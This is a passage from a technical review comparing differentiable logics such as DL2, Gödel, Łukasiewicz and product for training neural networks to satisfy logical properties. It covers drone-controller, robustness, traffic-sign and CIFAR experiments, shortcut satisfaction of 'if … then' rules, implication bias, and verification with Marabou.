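| Close to the line at a suitable angle: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81 (Yager: 85.94) |
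| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: output at most 0.187 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 |
| Close to the line: output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input | 0.00 | 71.88 | 93.75 |

Training with a logic made the controller less precise. The RMSE was 3% of the output range without a logic and rose to between 5% and 6% with one for the first property, about 9% for the second and about 10% for the third. For the last property, it was 15% with DL2 and 18% with the fuzzy rule.

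Small differences in the table mean little. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set of only 64 inputs, so DL2's lead on the third property would be two inputs. For the second property, an output can't be both below 0.184 and above 0.19, so one of the two comparisons is always fully true and all four fuzzy logics give the same penalty. Yager's result still differs from the other three by two inputs, which gives an idea of the random variation.

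The paper's overview of the logics prints DL2's "and" as a product and its "or" as a sum, the reverse of the correct rules. The experiment's code must have used the correct rules, because DL2 could not have learned the second property otherwise. At least one of that property's two penalties is always 0, so their product would always be 0.

Two of the regions don't match their descriptions. The third property defines "fast" as a local x-velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the stated range for x-velocity is 0.97 to 3.49. The limit would fit the y-velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04. As printed, the region contains no valid inputs, so the results for this property are hard to interpret.

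A box cannot represent the first property exactly, as Flinkow and colleagues partly acknowledge. A box needs a fixed limit for each coordinate, but whether the drone is above the line depends on both. They take the limit for y from the x-coordinate of the data point. For a data point with x = 20, every y of at least −18 counts as far above the line. Unless the code also fixes x, the box includes the position x = 1, y = −18, which is 17 metres below the line. The specification requires the controller to pitch down there, although the drone is already too low. Flinkow and colleagues mention that a convex hull, the smallest region without dents around a set of points, would describe such inputs more accurately but takes a lot of computation.

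## Which logic did best on robustness and class-group properties?

In most robustness tests, networks trained with the fuzzy comparison rule withstood the search for violations better than networks trained with DL2, though usually with lower accuracy. On a property about groups of traffic signs, Łukasiewicz led in 2023, came last in 2024, when Gödel led, and led again in 2025 by less than one percentage point.

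### The 2025 experiments

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan first released their comparison in 2024. They then replaced the experiments, and Flinkow and colleagues published the revised version in September 2025. In the revised version, the ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers had a violation close to almost every test image.

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers trained small convolutional networks, the standard type for images. For the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of road sign photos, they added a spatial transformer, which learns to crop and straighten the sign before the network classifies it. Each network trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. The researchers used GradNorm to balance the two losses and Auto-PGD to search for violations. To keep the search's computation manageable, they processed 1,024 to 4,096 images at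 a time.

Flinkow and colleagues give one result for each logic and property, with no repeated runs or measure of spread, so a lead of a point or less could come from the random starting weights.

### Robustness

The robustness property in this experiment is a single comparison with a permitted change of 0.1, so the experiment tests only the fuzzy comparison rule against DL2's.

| Dataset | Training | Correct classifications (%) | Holds at a random nearby image (%) | Holds at the image the search found (%) |
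|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | No logic | 99.17 | 79.41 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 92.97 | 99.44 | 80.82 |
| | Fuzzy | 91.02 | 100.00 | 93.47 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2 | No logic | 89.79 | 55.81 | 0.02 |
| | DL2 | 79.22 | 99.66 | 58.14 |
| | Fuzzy | 75.23 | 99.55 | 86.89 |

On MNIST, the fuzzy rule's constraint security was 12.65 points higher than DL2's, and its accuracy was 1.95 points lower. On Fashion-MNIST, its constraint security was 28.75 points higher and its accuracy 3.99 points lower. The two rules differed little when tested on random neighbours.

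The slopes of the two penalties may explain this, though the researchers did not test this explanation. Let d be the largest change in any output probability. DL2's penalty is d − 0.1, which has slope 1 for every violation. The fuzzy penalty is (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1), with slope 0.2/(d + 0.1)², which is 3.2 at d = 0.15 and 0.2 at d = 0.9. The fuzzy penalty therefore pushes 16 times as hard on this near miss as on this severe violation, and GradNorm can't change that ratio because it rescales the whole penalty. Constraint security counts how many images pass, so correcting near misses is an efficient way to raise it.

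The search for the worst nearby image probably favoured neither rule, because both penalties rise with d once it exceeds 0.1, so the worst image is the same under both.

However, the table shows only one balance between accuracy and security for each rule. A larger weight on DL2's penalty might have produced the same trade-off. In the property-driven framework's MNIST test, for example, the two rules were almost equally secure and DL2 was more accurate. An earlier traffic-sign test in *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) favoured the fuzzy rule on both accuracy and security. With ε set to 0.4 and the change limited to 0.01, the property held for 28.45% of images without a logic, 56.46% with DL2 and 68.76% with the fuzzy rule. Accuracy was 94.68%, 94.32% and 95.50%, respectively.

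Those traffic-sign figures may be too high. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and two photographs differ by at most 0.8 in every pixel, the image halfway between them is within 0.4 of both. If the property holds around both photographs, their outputs can differ by at most 0.02, so the network can't confidently assign them to different classes. High accuracy and frequent satisfaction together suggest that the search missed violations, unless few pairs of signs are this similar.

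The label can also change even when no probability changes by more than the permitted 0.1. If the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, a change of 0.1 in each can swap them. A less confident network can therefore satisfy the property more easily than a confident one, and the accuracy figures do not show how confident the networks were.

### Groups of traffic signs

The group property takes the constraint that Fischer and colleagues used on CIFAR-100 and applies it to six groups of signs, such as speed limits, danger signs and mandatory signs. For every nearby image, each group's total probability must be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. Logically, this is an "and" of six "or" statements. The property does not require the network to choose the right group.

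In 2025, ε was 16/255, or about 6% of the pixel range, and the results were:

| Logic | Correct classifications (%) | Holds at a random nearby image (%) | Holds at the image the search found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 98.66 | 96.64 | 63.61 |
| DL2 | 98.27 | 98.77 | 88.61 |
| Product | 98.27 | 98.87 | 92.77 |
| Yager | 98.23 | 99.15 | 93.08 |
| Gödel | 98.32 | 98.85 | 93.58 |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05 | 98.95 | 94.21 |

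Every logic raised constraint security by at least 25 points and lowered accuracy by at most 0.61 points. The four fuzzy logics are within 1.44 points of each other, too close to rank from single runs. DL2 differs from them by at least 4 points, which is more noticeable.

The researchers had run similar experiments twice before. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct classifications, then the percentage of images for which the property held.

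| Logic | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No logic | 89.93 / 49.97 | 56.73 / 22.15 |
| DL2 | 88.16 / 77.25 | 31.92 / 84.12 |
| Product | 86.52 / 77.56 | 28.00 / 79.76 |
| Yager | 87.47 / 76.47 | 33.44 / 90.06 |
| Gödel | 88.38 / 74.20 | 34.76 / 99.39 |
| Łukasiewicz | 85.26 / 78.43 | 34.13 / 74.54 |

The five logics ranked in exactly the opposite order in 2024 as in 2023. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, called Gödel's first place surprising because its "and" lacks shadow-lifting.

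The three rounds differ in so many ways that no single change can explain the reversals. In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues checked the property only on the images themselves, without searching for violations. They also gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and used the product "or" in every fuzzy logic, so that only the "and" varied. The 2024 round added a PGD search with ε = 0.6, almost ten times the 2025 value if the pixel scales match. It used VGG16, a large standard image classifier, which the 2025 round replaced with the smaller network that straightens the signs.

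The low accuracy in the 2024 class-group experiment is a further reason for caution. Even the network trained without a logic classified only 56.73% of the signs correctly, while its counterpart in the 2024 robustness experiment reached 94.68% on the same collection. Neither network used a logic, so the training settings or the way of measuring accuracy must have differed. The permitted region was also so large, with an ε of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, that the neighbourhood of every photograph included the same uniform grey image. A network can still satisfy the group property there by confidently choosing any group, even a wrong one.

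The search may also have affected the rankings, because a score near 100% can partly reflect a search that never left the flat region around an image that satisfies the property.

A smaller test gave yet another ranking. In *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) trained networks on the rule about opposite faces of a die, with ε = 16/255 as for the traffic signs. On 69 test images, constraint security was 8.7% without a logic, 7.3% with Gödel or product, and 37.7% with DL2. The two fuzzy logics each did worse than no logic by one image. An experimental logic reached 100%. It uses smooth substitutes for "max" and "min" and still has a gradient when a requirement holds.

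### What the gradients predict

DL2 and product took the last two places among the logics on the traffic signs in 2025. Both have shadow-lifting, so they should have led if that property decided the outcome. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong derivatives matter more than shadow-lifting, but DL2 came last even though its "and" has a strong derivative everywhere.

The gradient of the group property depends on the "or" and the comparison rule as well as the "and". The table gives the penalty for the whole property when two groups share all the probability between them, using the comparison rules from the 2025 experiment and p = 2 for Yager.

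| Logic | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.97 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Yager | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| DL2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

When a network moves from an even split between two groups to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is closer to a decision, but all four fuzzy penalties rise. They rise because the comparison rule measures ratios. A probability of 0.2 is ten times the lower limit of 0.02, so it counts as a severe violation. Under Gödel, the gradient pushes any group with a probability above 0.14 towards 0.98, even if another group already has more than half the probability. DL2's penalty falls steadily as one group becomes dominant. By this analysis, DL2 gives the best gradient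 directions, yet it had the lowest constraint security of the five logics in 2025.

Near misses are again the likely explanation. When the groups' probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, shifting probability to the larger group lowers the Gödel penalty at a rate of 16 and DL2's at a rate of 1.88. The 2025 network already satisfied the property at 96.64% of random neighbours without any logic, so many of its violations were probably small. On those images, the fuzzy penalties have steep gradients in the right direction. The prediction loss also pushes the network towards the correct sign, which can counteract the misleading gradient on undecided images.

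Łukasiewicz's changing position fits the theory better. Its "and" loses its gradient once the penalties of the parts add up to 1. When two groups share the probability equally, the penalties add up to 0.49 and the gradient remains. With three groups, they add up to 1.14 (0.38 each) and the gradient is zero. An accurate network with small permitted changes seldom divides its probability among three groups, but the weak 2024 network with ε = 0.6 may have done so often. In the 2024 experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups, Łukasiewicz was also the only logic that lowered satisfaction of the property, from 45.49% to 14.41%. A missing gradient can explain a lack of improvement, but not this drop.

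### Rules for road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tests detectors on driving videos with many more rules. A detector draws boxes around road users and traffic lights, then labels what is in each box, what it is doing and where it is. The paper adds 243 logical rules covering 41 labels to an existing collection of videos, and reports that leading detectors often violated them. One rule is that no box may be both a pedestrian and a cyclist, which in "or" form reads "not a pedestrian, or not a cyclist".

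In *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz compared three fuzzy logics on these rules, but first had to reduce the memory required. For 200 rules, 50 labels and 550,000 candidate boxes in a ten-frame sequence, a table with an entry for every combination takes about 20 GiB, and the usual calculation needs five. Most rules mention only two labels, so the researchers updated each rule's truth degree one label at a time, skipping labels the rule doesn't mention. On a 24 GiB graphics card, the usual method could handle at most 40 rules, while theirs handled all 243.

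They then trained detectors on different shares of the labelled data. The scores are mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 100.

| Logic | 10% of labels | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

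Gödel and Łukasiewicz helped most when labels were scarce, and product made almost no difference. With 10% of the data labelled and another 10% unlabelled, applying the rules to both after an initial training phase raised the detector's score for finding and labelling road users by up to 2.75 points over the detector trained without rules. The score does not measure how often the detector obeyed the rules. The results come from the best epoch on the validation data, which somewhat inflates every method's score.

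Stoian and colleagues averaged the truth degrees of all rules and boxes instead of joining them with a t-norm, so the logics differed only in their "or". The experiment therefore didn't test how the logics handle long "and" statements, even though it used many rules. Averaging also prevents Łukasiewicz from losing its gradient when many rules fail at once.

The derivatives of "or" do not explain why product did worst. Suppose a box scores 0.1 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "cyclist". Gödel lowers the pedestrian score at a rate of 1, product lowers the two scores at rates of 0.2 and 0.1, and Łukasiewicz changes neither. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, Gödel lowers the cyclist score at a rate of 1, product lowers the two scores at rates of 0.8 and 0.9, and Łukasiewicz lowers both at a rate of 1. Product's rates lie between those of the other two in the first case and are close to them in the second.

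Łukasiewicz's false satisfaction does little harm for rules like this one. If a label counts as assigned when its score is above 0.5, two labels whose scores add up to at most 1 can't both be assigned. This guarantee doesn't extend to rules that cover more labels. A rule against assigning three labels together has zero penalty when each label scores 0.6, even though the detector assigns all three.

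*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) compared Gödel and Łukasiewicz again on a larger set of driving videos, for detecting agents, actions and locations. Gödel scored higher on the validation data in all three tasks, by 0.46 to 1.63 points. On the test data, Gödel led by 1.05 points in one task, Łukasiewicz led by 0.47 in another, and the third was almost a tie. Enforcing the rules made training about 2.75 times slower.

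## Can a network satisfy an "if … then" property by making the "if" part false?

Yes. In 2025 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues, five of eight logics produced image classifiers that obeyed a set of "if … then" rules on over 99% of random nearby images but recognised fewer than one image in five. In a second experiment, the networks still read digits correctly, but four of them gave most of the probability to even digits whatever the image showed. Two research groups have proposed remedies that worked well in their own tests but don't remove the problem in general.

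### Class similarity on CIFAR-10

The first experiment used ten rules, one for each CIFAR-10 class. The rule for cats is "if the probability of 'cat' is at least 0.1, 'dog' must be at least as probable as 'frog'". It must hold for every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most 24/255, about 9% of their range. Flinkow and colleagues used a threshold instead of the more natural premise "the network classifies the image as a cat" because that premise is always fully true or fully false, and all fuzzy implications then give the same penalty. The threshold made the implications comparable, and it also introduced a score that training could lower.

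Each network first trained for ten epochs without the rules, so that it could already classify images when the penalty began. The last column is accuracy times constraint security, both as fractions. "Yager" is the name these experiments used for the function c^a.

| Training | Correct classifications (%) | Holds at a random nearby image (%) | Holds at the image the search found (%) | Accuracy × security |
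|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 62.83 | 64.96 | 36.96 | 0.23 |
| DL2 | 65.54 | 78.23 | 61.69 | 0.40 |
| Gödel | 58.94 | 65.08 | 86.08 | 0.51 |
| Goguen | 52.50 | 97.65 | 79.65 | 0.42 |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.66 | 99.97 | 97.07 | 0.18 |
| Yager | 16.59 | 99.47 | 24.60 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 16.05 | 99.21 | 9.54 | 0.02 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 13.93 | 99.38 | 21.79 | 0.03 |
| Reichenbach | 13.06 | 99.93 | 13.25 | 0.02 |

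Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the last five networks had lost nearly all their ability to classify images. Flinkow and colleagues attribute this to vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the networks lowered the "cat" score even for images of cats, so that the rule no longer applied. The researchers don't report how often the premises were false in this experiment, so their explanation rests on the fall in accuracy.

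A network can satisfy all ten rules by giving "airplane" a probability of 1 for every image. Nine premises are then false, and the tenth rule, "if 'airplane' is likely, 'ship' must be at least as probable as 'dog'", holds because "ship" and "dog" both have a probability of 0. This network classifies a tenth of the images correctly. No network can make all ten premises false at once, because ten probabilities below 0.1 would add up to less than 1.

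Except with Łukasiewicz, the networks that lost their accuracy didn't become secure. The search found violations for 75% to 90% of the images, compared with 63% for the network trained without a logic.

The ranking by accuracy roughly follows the derivatives of the implications. The Gödel implication never lowers a premise, and the network trained with it kept most of its accuracy. DL2 does lower premises, but mainly those near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an image of a cat gets 0.9 for "cat", 0.01 for "dog" and 0.05 for "frog". DL2's penalty is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.032. The penalty falls at a rate of 0.8 as "dog" rises or "frog" falls, but at only 0.04 as "cat" falls. Because the threshold is so low, most correct classifications score far above it, and DL2 does little to lower them.

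The fuzzy logics can't directly lower a "cat" score that is above 0.1 either, because their comparison rule has zero gradient there. The damage probably starts at images where the score has dropped below 0.1, including those the search finds. The "if … then" property already holds for these images, but most fuzzy implications keep pushing the score towards 0.

The choice of implication alone doesn't cause the collapse. In the group's 2023 study, the Reichenbach implication improved compliance with similar rules on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. The researchers did not search for counterexamples in that study, and they chose λ by trial.

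Flinkow and colleagues highlight Goguen as the best result in this experiment, although Gödel scores highest on their stated criterion, the product of accuracy and security. Gödel's security is suspect because it exceeds the 65.08% measured at random images. If its true security is at most 65.08%, its product is at most 0.38, below both Goguen and DL2. Choosing Goguen is therefore defensible, but not by the stated criterion. DL2 scores almost as well as Goguen and is the only logic that didn't reduce accuracy.

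### Even and odd digits on MNIST

The second experiment tried to teach a network that a 4 resembles other even digits more than odd ones. The specification joins two rules:

- If the even digits together have a probability of at least 0.6, the even digits other than the correct one must together be at least three times as probable as all odd digits.
- The same, with "even" and "odd" exchanged.

Both rules must hold for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.4. If a network recognises whether a digit is even or odd, each premise should be false for about half of the images. Flinkow and colleagues measured how often each premise was false. The two sums can't both reach 0.6, so at least one premise is always false. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, the excess is the share of cases in which both premises are false.

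| Training | Constraint security (%) | "Even" premise false (%) | "Odd" premise false (%) | Both false (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 25.18 | 62.75 | 55.54 | 18.29 |
| DL2 | 72.39 | 16.97 | 90.52 | 7.49 |
| Gödel | 89.47 | 94.45 | 94.96 | 89.41 |
| Goguen | 48.27 | 70.45 | 59.58 | 30.03 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 77.59 | 52.34 | 55.10 | 7.44 |
| Łukasiewicz | 99.93 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reichenbach | 99.94 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
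| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 99.72 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Yager | 99.57 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Prediction accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 91.7% in every case, so you can't tell from accuracy or security that anything went wrong with the last four networks. The "even" premise is never false for these networks, so their outputs for the even digits always sum to at least 0.6, including when the image shows a 3. Flinkow and colleagues write the opposite, that the even sum never exceeds the threshold and the odd sum always does. This contradicts the rates they report, unless they swapped the two rates.

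A network can favour even digits in this way and still give the right label. Suppose the image shows a 3, and the network assigns 0.19 to "3", 0.162 to each of the five even digits and 0 to the other odd digits. The even digits add up to 0.81, so the first rule applies. It is satisfied because 0.81 is at least 3 × 0.19 = 0.57. The odd digits add up to only 0.19, so the second rule, which is meant for images of odd digits, doesn't apply. The specification therefore holds, and the label is correct because "3" has the highest single probability. Yet the network assigns an 81% probability to the digit being even, which is the opposite of what the specification was meant to train it to do.

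This trick also limits how confident the network can be. When the first rule applies and holds, the odd digits have a total probability of at most 0.25. The five even digits have a total of at least 0.75, so at least one of them has 0.15 or more. To be the top prediction, the correct odd digit must have a probability between 0.15 and 0.25, so its lead over the runner-up is at most 0.1.

The trick probably explains the near-perfect security. A network that always favours even digits can satisfy the rules without recognising any digit, so changing the pixels can't easily make it fail. The Kleene–Dienes network, whose rates come closest to the expected half, has a security of only 77.59%. DL2's network also favoured even digits. Its even sum reached 0.6 in 83% of cases, although only about half of the images show even digits.

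In 89.41% of cases, the Gödel network instead left both parities below 0.6. This share almost exactly matches its constraint security, so nearly all of its compliance may be vacuous. The Gödel implication has no gradient for the premise, but the two rules share the same outputs, so improving the conclusion of one can falsify the premise of the other.

For example, suppose the image shows a 4, and the network gives 0.5 to "4", 0.4 to the other even digits and 0.1 to the odd digits. Both rules hold. In the second rule, the false premise 0.1 ≥ 0.6 still has a truth degree of 0.29, and the conclusion 0.1 ≥ 2.7 has a truth degree of 0.07. The Gödel implication returns 0.07, so the penalty is 0.93, and training moves probability from even to odd digits. For images of odd digits, training moves probability the other way. If we ignore the removal of the correct digit, the penalty is lowest, at 0.5,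 when even and odd digits are equally likely, except where one of the two groups has a probability of exactly 0.

### Shortcut satisfaction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, demonstrated the problem by training a network on MNIST with the labels for the digit 6 removed. In their place, they supplied the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, then the original image is a 6. The network was meant to recognise the turned image as a 9 and conclude that the original is a 6. It could instead satisfy the rule by no longer recognising turned sixes as nines, which makes the "if" part false.

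They measured the two ways of satisfying the rule separately on images of sixes. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | All digits correct (%) | Turned 6 not read as 9 (%) | 6 read as 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

DL2 raised compliance with the rule from 27.4% to 91.3%, but the whole gain came from the shortcut of making the "if" part false. The way classifiers compute probabilities helps to explain this. If a class has probability p, raising its raw score changes p at the rate p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to 0. For the turned image, a network that has never seen the label "6" might give "6" a probability of 0.001 and "9" a probability of 0.9. The rule, written as "the probability of 9 is 0, or the probability of 6 is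 1", has a DL2 penalty of 0.9 × 0.999. Lowering the raw score for "9" reduces this penalty 100 times as fast as raising the raw score for "6".

Li and colleagues replace DL2's sum and product with weighted averages. Each part of an "and" or an "or" gets a weight, called a dual variable, and the weights add up to 1. As gradient descent trains the network to reduce the penalty, the weight in an "and" shifts towards the part with the largest violation, and the weight in an "or" shifts towards the part with the smallest. If the weights settle, the penalty equals the largest or smallest violation, as in the Gödel logic. Until then, every part with a positive weight receives a gradient.

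One of their examples shows the benefit. The formula "v² ≤ −1, or 3v ≥ 2" can only hold through its second part. At v = 0, the violations are 1 and 2. The plain minimum selects the first, whose slope is zero there, so training stalls. With equal weights, the penalty has a slope of −1.5, so v rises until it reaches 2/3, where the formula holds.

The weights alone don't prevent the shortcut, though, as the driving controller shows. The method first rewrites the specification as "(q < 0.5 or b ≥ 0.8) and (q < 0.5 or t ≤ 0.1)". At q = 0.7, b = 0.6 and t = 0.3, every violation is 0.2. With equal weights, lowering the pedestrian score reduces the penalty at a rate of 0.5, while braking harder and reducing the throttle each reduce it at a rate of 0.25. The violation of q < 0.5 therefore shrinks fastest, the weights shift towards it, and the network stops detecting the pedestrian. In the digit test,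 training on labelled nines probably penalised the network for failing to recognise nines, so learning the 6 was easier. Even there, the method misread about half of the turned sixes, compared with 27.4% without the rule.

The other half of the method removes the need to choose λ. It squares each penalty and divides it by twice the average penalty in the batch. The gradient for a violation of average size then stays at about 1 as the violations shrink, until the average reaches a floor of 0.01.

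Li and colleagues also prove that their penalty is monotonic, meaning that if one specification implies another, the first has a penalty at least as large as the second's. DL2 lacks this property. If A has a penalty of 0.5 and B a penalty of 3, DL2 gives "A or B" a penalty of 1.5, which is larger than A's even though A implies "A or B". But the theorem by Li and colleagues is too general as stated. The formula "(x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0) and (x ≤ 0 or y ≥ 1)" implies x ≤ 0, because y can't be both at most 0 and at least 1. At x = 5 and y = 0.5, their penalty for the formula is 0.5, while their penalty for x ≤ 0 is 5. The theorem does hold when the implication follows from "and" and "or" alone.

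*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* later repeated the missing-6 experiment with several methods and did not reproduce Li and colleagues' main result. Averaged over ten runs, their method recognised 0.0% of the sixes and took the shortcut on 96.9%. The networks in this test trained for 5 epochs on 10,000 samples, while Li and colleagues trained theirs for 60 epochs, so the weights may not have had time to settle.

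The paper's own method, which encodes rules as matrices, recognised 92.3% of the sixes. The paper attributes this success to an encoding that forces each statement to be almost fully true or false, but its formula doesn't do that. For this rule, the penalty is −log(1 − max(p₉ − p₆, 0)), where p₉ is the turned image's probability of being a 9 and p₆ the original's probability of being a 6. The penalty is 0 whenever p₆ is at least p₉, even if both are 0.1. It is also the negative logarithm of the Łukasiewicz implication. The same implication can therefore help a network learn a missing concept, as it did here, or make it lose existing ones, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where accuracy was 18.66%.

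### Implication bias

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trace the problem to examples that have little to do with the rule. They call a penalty implication-biased if it can reward lowering a premise whose truth degree is already close to 0. All the fuzzy implications they examine have this bias. The one they call Gödel, max(1 − a, c), is actually the Kleene–Dienes implication. The real Gödel implication does not have the bias under their definition, but the even/odd experiment shows that a network trained with it can still end up with false premises.

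In their illustration, a small network classifies objects by shape and colour. There are four kinds of object, such as blue circles and green squares, and the training data has labels only for shape. At first the network predicts the colours correctly. After training with the rule "if blue, then circle" and the Reichenbach implication, it no longer predicts blue for any object.

Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 objects are blue circles, which the network scores 0.9 for both "blue" and "circle", and that it scores the other 75 objects 0.05 for both. Reichenbach lowers each object's "blue" score at a rate of 1 minus its "circle" score. This rate is 0.1 for each blue circle and 0.95 for each other object, which adds up to 2.5 for the blue circles and about 71 for the others. Lowering "blue" is correct for the other 75 objects, but the same weights also produce the blue circles' scores, so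 the combined updates can lower those too.

He and colleagues therefore give less weight to examples with a low penalty. They tried three versions:

- drop every example whose penalty is below a threshold;
- square each penalty;
- square the penalties below the threshold and leave the rest unchanged.

Squaring the penalty ℓ works because the gradient of ℓ² is 2ℓ times the gradient of ℓ. An example's gradient is multiplied by 0.1 if its penalty is 0.05, and by 1.6 if its penalty is 0.8.

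They tested this on equations made of CIFAR-10 images, with each class standing for a digit. The network learned from 100 rules such as "if the first image is a 5 and the second a 2, the third is a 0 and the fourth a 7". With one labelled image per class, the ordinary Reichenbach penalty gave an accuracy of 19.0%, Semantic Loss 67.9%, both squaring and dropping 85.8%, and the mixed version 83.2%. On CIFAR-100, with rules such as "if shark, then fish" and again one labelled image per class, the gain almost vanished. Accuracy was 23.0% without rules, 22.9% with the ordinary penalty and at most 23.6% with the new versions.

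The large gain on equations may partly come from the choice of λ. He and colleagues used λ = 0.7 for both the ordinary penalty and their own versions, but tried six values for Semantic Loss. Their versions reduce the weight of most examples, which also shrinks the total penalty, so a smaller λ might have recovered some of the accuracy lost with the ordinary penalty. He and colleagues expect the bias to matter little when the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and the training method is robust.

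He et al. found that adding the reverse of each rule, a seemingly simpler fix, didn't help when rules were missing. A network can't satisfy "blue if and only if circle" by erasing "blue" alone, but a reversed rule can be false if the original rules are incomplete. If they say that sharks and rays are fish but omit trout, the reversed version implies that every fish is a shark or a ray.

Reweighting whole examples doesn't change how training divides the correction within each one. Squaring DL2's penalty of 0.08 for the controller multiplies all its derivatives by 0.16, so the pedestrian score still gets twice the gradient of braking or throttle. With the sigmoidal Reichenbach implication, which also gives little weight to nearly satisfied rules, accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapsed to 16.05%. Both remedies can help a network learn a concept from rules, but neither protects a premise that has to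 stay true. Labels for the premise protect it, and so does using a premise that depends only on the input.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy rules without making any premise false, by misclassifying the images. The 2026 paper on reasoning shortcuts illustrates this with four sums of handwritten digits: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The training data gives the sum for each pair of images, but no labels for single digits. If the network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, the last two sums become 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, which are still correct. Reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2 also works. Measuring how often premises are false would not expose the error, because every rule applies and every sum is right. Detecting it requires labels for the individual digits.

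The paper also compared fuzzy logics on the full task, which includes all pairs of digits. The networks learned only from the sums, and the scores are the percentage of single digits they classified correctly.

| "And" and "or" | Digits correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Product | 91.7 |
| Product, computed with logarithms | 90.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 87.5 |
| Gödel | 82.9 |

The first two rows use the same function and differ only in how the computer evaluates it, so gaps of about one percentage point mean little. Even the larger gaps are uncertain, because the matrix method scored 88.5% in this comparison and 95.4% in another table for what appears to be the same task. The paper attributes Gödel's low score to its sparse gradient.

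This ranking is weak evidence of how well each logic resists either kind of shortcut. Only one reading of the digits is consistent with the sums of all pairs, so no reasoning shortcut exists. The network can't make the sum false either, because the sum is part of the training data. The test mainly measures how well each logic passes a gradient back from the sum to the digits.

Ruling out the wrong readings doesn't guarantee that training finds the right one. In the version with four sums, adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines every digit, because 2 must then be read as 2, which leaves only 3 and 4 for the other two digits. With this fifth sum, NeurASP, a system that combines a network with a logical solver, read 97.4% of the digits correctly. The matrix method reached 68.3%, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, stayed at 19.1%, about the score of always giving the same answer.

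## Does a low penalty mean that the property holds?

A low penalty does not mean that the property holds. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained one network with DL2 and another with the fuzzy comparison rule. A search found no violation near any MNIST test image for either network, but a formal verifier checked 500 of those images and found violations near more than half of them, for both networks.

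### Zero penalty, failed search and proof

A penalty of zero applies only to the input it was computed for. If DL2's penalty is 0 for a camera image, the driving controller obeys its specification on that image, but it could still violate it on a slightly different one. With Łukasiewicz and Yager, a zero penalty doesn't guarantee that the controller obeys the specification even on the original image, because their "or" can count as fully true when neither part holds.

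Constraint security covers the neighbourhood of each input, but a search evaluates only some of the points in it. For example, suppose a network with one input x outputs the sum of two nodes, max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x), and this output must be at most 0.08 for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. A search that evaluates x = 0.45 and x = 0.57 gets outputs of 0.05 and 0.07 and reports no violation, but at x = 0.6 the output is 0.1. The worst value that a search finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst value in the region. Flinkow and colleagues correctly call it a lower bound in one passage but mistakenly call it an upper bound in another.

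A formal proof has to cover every permitted x, including those that no search has tried.

### What Marabou and Vehicle do

Marabou, the verifier in these experiments, is the successor to Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu. Like Reluplex, it searches for an input that violates the property and proves that the property holds if there is no such input.

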